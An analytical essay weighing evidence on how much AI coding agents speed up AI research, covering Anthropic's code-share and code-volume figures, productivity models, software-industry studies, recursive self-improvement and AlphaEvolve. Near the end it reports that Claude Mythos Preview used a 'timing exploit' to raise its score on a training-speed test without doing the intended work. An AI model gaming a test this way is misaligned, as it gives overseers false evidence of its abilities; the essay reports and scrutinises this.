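The September figure is harder to interpret because the unit changed. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also does not make clear how much of Claude's code goes into production without human changes. If Claude made nine changes of 50 lines each and an engineer made one of 550 lines, Claude would have made 90% of the changes but written only 45% of the lines. Claude's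 share may well have risen over the four months between the 80% and 90% figures, since everything else Anthropic reports also suggests an increase, but the two figures do not show by how much.

Neither company's figures separate training code from product code, and the model-written share could differ widely between the two. If training code made up a fifth of what Anthropic merged, and Claude wrote half of the training code and all of the rest, its overall share would still be 90%. The model-written share could also be higher for training code, because researchers at an AI company may be quicker than other staff to hand work to a model.

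### Amodei's forecast and Greenblatt's estimate

A forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei started a public dispute over these definitions. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. The forecast was bold even for Anthropic, where Claude had been writing only a few per cent of merged code until February 2025.

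The forecast's six months ended in September 2025. That month, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought the forecast had failed because the company had not dismissed 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and a number of its customers. Benioff asked whether this meant the model was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code. Amodei said it was "on many teams", but "not uniformly". Much of the press reported his first answer but left out this qualification.

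In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim. He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and more like 50% across the company. If the count included all code that was of any use, such as scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90%. He thought most people would take Amodei to mean merged code or something near it, so he judged that the forecast had not come true.

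Greenblatt did not have access to Anthropic's records, so his 50% is an informed outsider's estimate based on public statements and private conversations with employees. An employee had told a conference audience that the share was 90%, which Greenblatt considered plainly false. Anthropic has since confirmed part of his account. In a footnote to its essay, it also distinguishes merged code from one-off scripts and reports a lower share for merged code. The essay gives no percentage for autumn 2025, but half would fit a rise from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

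Greenblatt also estimated that Amodei's forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true on a reasonable definition, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving a range of 70% to 90% early that year. By May the measured share was above 80%. Whether it had reached 90% depends on how much the tracing system missed and on whether generated files should be counted. The September figure, 18 months after the forecast, was above 90%, but it was a share of "contributions", a term left undefined. Amodei was right about the direction, but his date was at least several months too early for his own company, and Greenblatt's range was more accurate.

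As Greenblatt acknowledged, this is a charitable reading of Amodei's original forecast, which did not mention Anthropic. The forecast was much further off for professional programming in general. Every share that Thubron reported for other technology companies in spring 2026 was below 90%, and several were below 50%.

Greenblatt's larger complaint was that Amodei had not clearly corrected himself, and had an incentive to make both his forecast and AI progress look good. He asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more formal document, such as a system card, and to specify what it included. The 2026 essay did much of this. By then Amodei had made a more ambitious forecast, saying in January 2026 that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, as Fortune (2026) reported. The share of code written by AI cannot test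 that forecast, because software engineering also includes deciding what to build and checking that it works.

### What a share of 90% means for output

Amodei and Greenblatt also disagreed about how much a 90% share would raise productivity. Amodei said engineers could concentrate on the hardest 10% of the code, or on supervising a group of models, and "end up being 10 times more productive" (The Hans India, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code*). Greenblatt guessed that the gain was less than twofold.

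A team that writes 100 lines of code a day might start using a model that adds 900 more, all for things nobody would have bothered to write before, such as tests of trivial cases and web pages for viewing minor results. The model would then be writing 90% of the team's code. If each of its lines were worth a hundredth of a handwritten line, the 900 would be worth nine handwritten lines, and the team's useful output would have risen by 9%.

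A second team also writes 100 lines a day and adds 900 from a model, but its new lines do the same kind of work as the old ones and do it equally well. The model's share is again 90%, while useful output is ten times what it was. More generally, if a model-written line is worth v times as much as a handwritten one, and people write as much as before, useful output rises by a factor of

(100 + 900v) / 100 = 1 + 9v.

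Amodei's tenfold gain requires v = 1. For Greenblatt's guess of less than two to be right, v must be below about 0.11.

Greenblatt gave two reasons to expect v to be low. AI lets people produce large amounts of very low-value code with little effort, which raises the model's share much more than it raises output. Staff at an AI company may also use the model wherever they can, to learn how to use it well and to test their own product, even where it saves them little time. A reader objected in the comments that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and that with 90% of merged code coming from AI, a gain below fourfold would be surprising. In the formula, a fourfold gain means that v is one third. The objection is reasonable about quality, but code can be correct and tidy yet of little use, and reviewers tend to catch bad code more reliably than unnecessary code.

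Amdahl's law is another problem for Amodei's reasoning. Hard code takes longer per line, so the hardest tenth of the code used to take more than a tenth of the engineers' time. If it took half their time, handing the rest to models could at most double their output.

Anthropic studied its staff's use of AI in August 2025. かわさき reports in *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開* that 27% of the tasks Claude helped with would not have been done without AI. Many were low-priority jobs or small repairs that staff had not considered worth an engineer's time, although fixing small faults makes a codebase pleasanter to work in. The other 73% would have been done anyway, so Claude replaced human effort in those tasks. These percentages count tasks rather than lines of code, and a minor task can easily produce more lines than an important one.

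### Eight times as much code, then 45 times

The figures for code volume have risen even faster than those for the share written by models. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Business Standard, the prospectus put the average daily volume per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

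The sources give different baselines for the earlier figure. The opening of Anthropic's essay compares 2026 with 2021 to 2025, while *RSI Is the New AGI* uses the first quarter of 2023. Choosing early 2023 or 2024 makes little difference, because Anthropic says the daily volume per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. Including 2025 raises the baseline, because the volume had started to climb by then. If engineers produced twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and 8 times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

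This discrepancy is small next to the rise that followed. Output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, from 8 to 45, after taking well over a year to grow eightfold.

Part of the jump may come from a change in what Anthropic counted. The earlier figure was for code "merged" and the later one for code "contributed", which might include files or experiments that the first count left out. "Typical" and "average" can also differ a lot when a few people produce most of the code. If nine of ten engineers produce 8 times as much code as in 2024 and the tenth produces 378 times as much, the typical engineer produces 8 times as much and the average is 45 times. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes the new figure as the output of "the average Anthropic engineer", but no engineer in this example is close to the average.

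Such extremes are plausible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code...*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, has said he manages tens of thousands of agents at once on some days. Still, the essay also uses "on average" for the eightfold rise, so the difference in wording may mean nothing.

There was probably a large real increase as well. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The usage figure covers every kind of work and would also rise if staff switched to more expensive models, but growth this large makes a sharp increase in code quite believable. Anthropic attributes the steeper climb in 2026 to models having begun to work alone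 for longer. Agents can also pass work to other agents, so the amount of code no longer depends on how many sessions a person can follow.

An agent can also add to the count without adding much to the codebase. If it rewrites a 2,000-line file five times in a month, a tally of merged lines may rise by 10,000 while the file stays the same length. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding the count. But rewriting code now takes so little effort that the count can rise even when nobody is trying to inflate it.

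The volume figures can also be used to check the shares. If engineers in the third quarter of 2026 had typed as much code as they did in 2024, their work would have made up about 2% of the new total (1/45). If almost 10% of the lines had come from something other than Claude, those lines alone would be more than four times everything an engineer produced in 2024. People are unlikely to have been typing four times as much as before, since many at the company say they have stopped typing code. Either Claude's true share was closer to 98%, or the remainder was mostly generated files and lines that the tracing system had missed, or "contributions" does not mean lines of code.

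Anthropic also grew, from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae. If the number of engineers grew in proportion, the company as a whole was producing about 250 times as much code per day as in 2024 (45 × 5.6). Since a year has about 250 working days, that would be roughly as much code every working day as in the whole of 2024. A company seems unlikely to find that much work as valuable as what its engineers were doing before.

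Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect its code to check how much of it models wrote. Infobae notes that the company warns investors that third parties have not independently verified several of its operating metrics. It also cites AI News Today's comment that the 90% figure also serves as advertising, since Anthropic sells the tool that produced the code.

Anthropic's engineers cannot be reading all of this code closely. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500, and reading them in an eight-hour day would mean getting through more than nine lines a minute and doing nothing else. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is useful, since the original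 engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed most of them too.

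## From more code to faster research

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By Amdahl's law, if coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8)). Even instant coding would only double the job's speed.

The law applies when each project needs as much code as it did before. A researcher who finished 1.8 times as many projects would then write 1.8 times as much code, and that multiple could not exceed two however fast coding became. If Anthropic's researchers really produce eight times as much code, they must be writing far more of it for each hour of other work. How much faster their research goes depends on how useful the extra code is.

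### Kwa's estimate

Kwa, the METR researcher who concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, worked backwards from the code count. He used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which gives research output as

Y = C^β × N^(1−β).

Here C is the quantity of code, N is the quantity of everything else a researcher does (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues), and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If the quantity of code rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the middle of the answers he got when he asked people what was reasonable. An eightfold increase in code therefore gives a first estimate of about 2.8, the square root of 8, for uplift, the factor by which a person's useful output rises with AI help.

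This is higher than the 1.8 from Amdahl's law because the formula lets plentiful code make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick variants of an experiment and spend less time working out which one to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Amdahl's law has σ = 0, meaning that the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, and Cobb-Douglas has σ = 1. Nobody knows the value for AI research, so Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply for a range of values.

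| σ | Gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, sensible researchers spend less time on it, so only a very large gain in speed could produce eight times as much, and that gain frees many hours for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, so the result is stable partly by luck. Kwa rejected values of σ below 0.5 because he doubted that coding was more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's staff spent less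 than 17% of their time on it.

The result is much more sensitive to β. In the Cobb-Douglas version, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and about 1.7 if they spent a quarter. Kwa acknowledged substantial uncertainty about β but kept it at 0.5 throughout.

He also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for plotting results, much more than high-stakes code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, low-stakes code would now be about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.5. Across the shares he found plausible, the uplift was between 2.3 and 2.7.

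### The value of an extra line

All these estimates assume that new code is as good and as concise as old code of the same kind. Kwa took seriously the possibility that new code is wordier. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 gives 4.4, and with that figure the version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubted that wordiness explained much more than that. In late 2025, models already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and code per person was 2.5 times its old level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, and he thought the newer models were not much wordier than the ones they replaced.

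A more serious problem is code that works but barely matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR had used AI to diagram every dependency between the tasks in a project, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for one check. Kwa argued that such work must have some value if people use their time rationally. If AI makes a job 25 times as fast and somebody chooses to do it, the result should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the same amount of core work. In the earlier example of a team that adds 900 AI-written lines to its own 100, lines worth only that minimum would raise useful output by 36%.

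Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible for a single researcher but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. He estimated that Anthropic would then be producing about 2.5 times as much real code, and said the argument "falls apart". For that increase, Kwa's first formula would give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questioned which staff the figure covered, since it is an average over everyone who contributes code and a surge among product engineers would be weak evidence of faster research.

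One commenter on the essay thought that most of the extra code was probably for products such as Claude Code and Cowork, which would be a rational use of time for a company that wants customers but would add little to research. The same commenter noted that the argument could run in reverse. Kwa assumed that people divide their time well and inferred that code must substitute fairly easily for other work. Someone who doubts this substitution could infer instead that people now spend too much time producing code. Another commenter proposed a simple way to test for wordiness, by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code and comparing how much was left.

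Anthropic's later figure gives more reason to doubt that the lines are equal in value. If the 45-fold rise the company reported for the third quarter of 2026 is comparable with the earlier one, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 6.7. At σ = 0.5 the uplift would be 3.7, but only if coding had become about 550 times as fast, which would cut an eight-hour job to less than a minute. A growing share of the new code must be worth much less than the old, and there is no obvious reason for this to have started only in the third quarter.

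### What other software firms got for their code

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot follow its code to see what it achieved, but they have done so at another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company set no limit on their use of AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Output had therefore roughly doubled when AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, whereas Amodei had associated a 90% share with a tenfold gain.

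Some of the doubling came from changes that affected the whole company. To exclude these, the study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same in those months. This left a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. The gain started at about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and it grew with use. Two alternative methods put the average effect at 14% to 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

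The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But spending per pull request on AI tools rose more than tenfold, and the company had trouble checking the work. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

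The company eased its bottleneck by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. That measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody on staff understands.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents supervised by a developer and agents that work alone.

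| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 17-fold rise in lines of code came with a 30% rise in releases. Kwa's first formula would give an uplift of about 4 for that much extra code. Most of the gain disappeared at the stages where people still had to review the work, combine it and decide what to publish. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not.

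Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, half the lowest value Kwa considered plausible. Their elasticity describes stages of software production, while his describes coding and other research work, so the two need not match. But if 0.25 applied at Anthropic, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to produce eight times as much code under Kwa's equations. If coding were eight times as fast, the equations would give 2.8 times as much code and an uplift just below 2, and the rest of the eightfold rise would be code that researchers did not need.

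The GitHub figures could overstate or understate AI's effect. They average each developer's percentage change, which gives people who rarely code as much weight as people who code all day. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like an AI company's engineers. Developers who adopted either of two ordinary tools without AI also made more commits (14% and 23%), so part of the increase may come from people adopting tools when they are about to get busy. However, counting releases would miss any increase in how much each release contains.

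### How far an AI laboratory resembles these firms

Like Anthropic, the company that He and colleagues studied was enthusiastic about AI, had a generous budget for AI tools, and had developers who mostly used Claude Code. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, but Anthropic's staff have further advantages, including early access to unreleased models and a codebase that is only a few years old. The age of the code seems to matter, because adopting AI raised output by 44% in the business software company's newer code and by a statistically uncertain 12% in code from before 2022.

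Research code also has a shorter route to being useful. A software firm gains nothing from a feature until somebody has reviewed it, released it and persuaded customers to use it. A researcher can run a rough script once, read the result and throw the script away. The steep drop-off between code and releases on GitHub should therefore be smaller in a laboratory, at least for experiments. Changes to the code for a large training run are different, since a mistake can waste weeks of computing time. A laboratory's experiments also need large numbers of processors, a constraint that most software firms don't face.

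*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without these signs, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Companies do not usually publish the code that trains their best models, and they may review it more strictly.

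### Ideas, judgement and computing power

Code review is also the first bottleneck that Anthropic names. The company says its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. A commenter on Kwa's essay who builds products with coding agents described a seemingly opposite problem. His team could test ideas faster than before but found good ones about as often. Both accounts could be true if easier experiments and plentiful suggestions make it harder to choose among ideas. Anthropic considers Claude weakest at this part of the job.

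Anthropic argues that this need not hold progress back much. In its view, big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose research problems well, each person could direct much more work than before. This reasonably explains why uplift can be large without full automation, but the limit remains, because a researcher who directs ten projects at once still has limited time to judge the results.

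Computing power limits the pace of research even when people have time to spare, so Kwa distinguishes a researcher's uplift from the speed of research as a whole. He uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the speed of research rises with (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

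Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by the same rule would make research about 1.6 times as fast without help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, and AI would account for a factor of two.

Coding agents also compete with experiments for processors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. It also cites OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but it could now be large enough to take processors away from experiments.

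### When the help compounds

A model that speeds up research helps its successor, but whether that help compounds depends on what the successor does for the model after it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls it a "recursive gain" when a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Its definition of recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue through a sequence of systems.

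Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that a company could test. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. The answer depends on a loop with three links, and each link has a strength that they try to estimate:

1. More research produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power to reach a given ability. On the rough historical record, 1% more research effort gives about 1% more efficiency.
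2. More efficient algorithms produce better models. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model.
3. Better models increase the effective amount of research. The evidence on this link is poorest.

If each point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%, the 0.065 points produce another 1% of extra research, equal to the 1% that started the loop, and the gain sustains itself. Each round of gains is larger than the last if the figure is above 15%, and smaller if it is below. At 9% per point, for example, an initial 10% boost to research leads to further boosts of about 6%, 3.5% and 2%, and the total levels off at around 24%. At 20% per point, the same initial boost would lead to further boosts of 13%, then 17%, and so on until something else limited the growth.

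The 9% figure is their estimate for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated their own uplift at four times, which is 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. A rate of 15% per point would have required an uplift of more than nine times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that the effect on research as a whole is smaller because research also needs computing power. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift makes research 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% per point.

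This is fairly good evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself on average over that period. It is weaker evidence about the most recent models, because the uplift was probably not spread evenly. If all of it had come from the last six points and none from the first ten, each of those six would have brought 26%, or about 13% after Greenblatt's adjustment. Code per person at Anthropic grew slowly in 2025 and quickly in 2026, so the later points probably did bring more of the uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

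Even a loop that passed the threshold could later fall below it. AI is likely to help most where success is easy to check, such as making code run faster on existing processors. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI keeps making one of them cheaper. The total cost can never fall by more than half, for the same reason that instant coding could not make a researcher more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting period of acceleration a "growth spurt", which ends when the other process dominates the cost. Some improvements also have limits of their own. For example, software that already uses half of a processor's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

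Other improvements may need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that many past advances in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, automated researchers could find good methods faster than a company could afford training runs big enough to benefit from them. A lack of data could also slow progress. A model that excels at optimising software may still lack good examples of less orderly work, so the loop could speed up gains on benchmarks without helping customers as much.

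The condition excludes money by design. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more processors and staff, and these improve the next model whether or not AI does any of the research. Progress can therefore speed up from year to year even if each improvement takes more work than the last and the research loop is too weak to sustain itself.

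## Tasks with a measured result

Google and Anthropic have both published results from giving models automatically scored tasks, such as making a program run faster. These scores avoid the main problem with counting lines of code, which is that lines that achieve nothing are counted too. But work that scores highly on one task can still do little to improve the next model overall.

### How AlphaEvolve works

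AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, uses Gemini models to improve an existing program by repeated trial. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, a person supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns any version of the program into a score. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
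2. A Gemini model proposes a change, in the form of a block of code to find and a block to put in its place.
3. The agent applies the change and runs the evaluation function on the result.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database, which supplies the next prompt.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps some unusual ones, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer, better ones. New programs can go through small tests first, so that only promising ones reach the more demanding tests.

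The feedback accounts for much of the success. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time, the results on two mathematical problems were clearly worse. *JAXBench* (2026) reports a similar effect for kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying matrices, on specialised processors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 144 attempts at each of five kernels for TPUs, Google's AI processors. When its attempts were independent, it produced a correct kernel for only one of the five, and the average speed-up was 1.07 times. When it could build on earlier attempts and had extra context, it produced correct kernels for all five, and the average speed-up was 3.8 times. The speed-ups are measured against code from an automatic compiler, which is usually easier to beat than an expert's code.

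### What AlphaEvolve did for Google

The result with the best evidence concerns Google's data centres. A scheduler called Borg assigns jobs to machines, and it wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free. AlphaEvolve found a formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

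−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms lower the score least when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use the same share of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 20 processors and 10 GB free scores about −9, and the job would leave it with 18 free processors but only 2 GB of free memory.

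Google tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then deployed it on all its machines. Measurements after deployment confirmed that the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This figure covers everything Google runs in its data centres, so only part of the gain can have gone to AI research.

The claim about Gemini concerns a kernel that multiplies large matrices during training. The kernel divides each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the hardware. Engineers had written rules for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve wrote better ones by timing each candidate on real TPUs. It changed only how the kernel divided the work, not the underlying mathematics. Google held back half of the matrix shapes to test whether the new rules worked on shapes that AlphaEvolve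 had not optimised for.

Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. They do not say whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share of the work. Google DeepMind's launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same figures. According to the post, AlphaEvolve cut engineering time from weeks to days of automated experiments, while the paper gives the starting figure as several months.

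### Why 23% became 1%

Amdahl's law, applied in reverse, gives the kernel's share. If the kernel takes up a fraction p of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the time saved is

p × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19p.

For this to equal 1% of the total, p must be about 5.3%. If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, p is about 4.3%. On either reading, even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time.

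A one per cent gain is still useful because it takes a day off a 100-day training run, but it has little effect on how good the next model is. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it would take about 250 such gains to equal the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models can find these gains in days, a company can look for many that would not have justified months of an engineer's time, though Google has published only one for Gemini's training.

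Two other results in the paper bear less on training. AlphaEvolve made a kernel for attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, 32% faster. That kernel was used to run a finished model for users, so the speedup made the model cheaper to run. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary chip-design software independently found the same improvement later in the process.

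A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. The agent had taken two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken months. It had also cut by 20% the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to customers, repeats the 2025 figures. Google may have found further savings and not published them.

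According to the update, the payments firm Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a much larger gain than Google's. Klarna probably gained so much more because its code had more room for improvement, whereas specialists had already tuned the Gemini kernel. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar agent at Meta, reports that the agent made kernels for production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours. As with Google's 23% speedup, the overall benefit depends on each kernel's share of total running time.

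### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

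If the original code took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the researcher's 15 minutes, and Mythos Preview's a little over a minute. The task and the checks stay the same, so this comparison between models is much cleaner than comparing code counts from different years. The results are strong evidence that Claude improved greatly at this kind of work.

The 52-fold gain means little outside the test, and Anthropic warns readers not to take it as a speed-up in real training. Its size depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. If Claude left the amount of arithmetic unchanged, the original code must have used less than 2% of the processor's capacity (1/52). A company that spends vast sums on a training run is unlikely to start with code that slow. Google's 1% came from code that experts had already worked on, and the difference between the two figures is probably due more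 to the starting code than to the models' abilities.

Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research. The claim is plausible for a fixed task, but the comparison with humans is poorly documented. The essay does not give the number of people behind the estimate, how far they would have got in a week instead of a day, how long Claude worked, or how much computing power it used.

Claude has also found ways to cheat at such tests. The section on automated research tasks in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a note on reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended work). *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that card, lists a "timing exploit" in the language-model training test as one of two new forms of reward hacking. Such an exploit shortens the measured time without speeding up the training. The 52-fold figure is an average, so a few false results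 could inflate it. Anthropic's essay does not mention the exploit or explain how any affected runs were handled in the average.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Making code faster requires little judgement about what to work on. Anthropic tried to measure that judgement using its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. It selected sessions in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.

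Various Claude models then read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases (about 66) and those of Mythos Preview in 64% (about 83).

Anthropic chose the moments because the researchers had gone wrong, so a win rate above half does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. If a researcher and a model each chose a good next step 70% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the model would still choose well at about 70% of the moments when the researcher chose badly. It would therefore win about 70% of the comparisons, despite being no better than the researcher. A score of 64% is compatible with a model that is somewhat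 worse.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined. If researchers take a detour at a fraction d of their decisions and choose well at the rest, and if the 20% holds for Mythos Preview, its overall win rate is

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d).

If researchers took a detour at one decision in ten, the model would win about 24% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if they took detours at more than 68% of their decisions. Real decisions don't divide neatly into good and bad, but the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on which moments were chosen.

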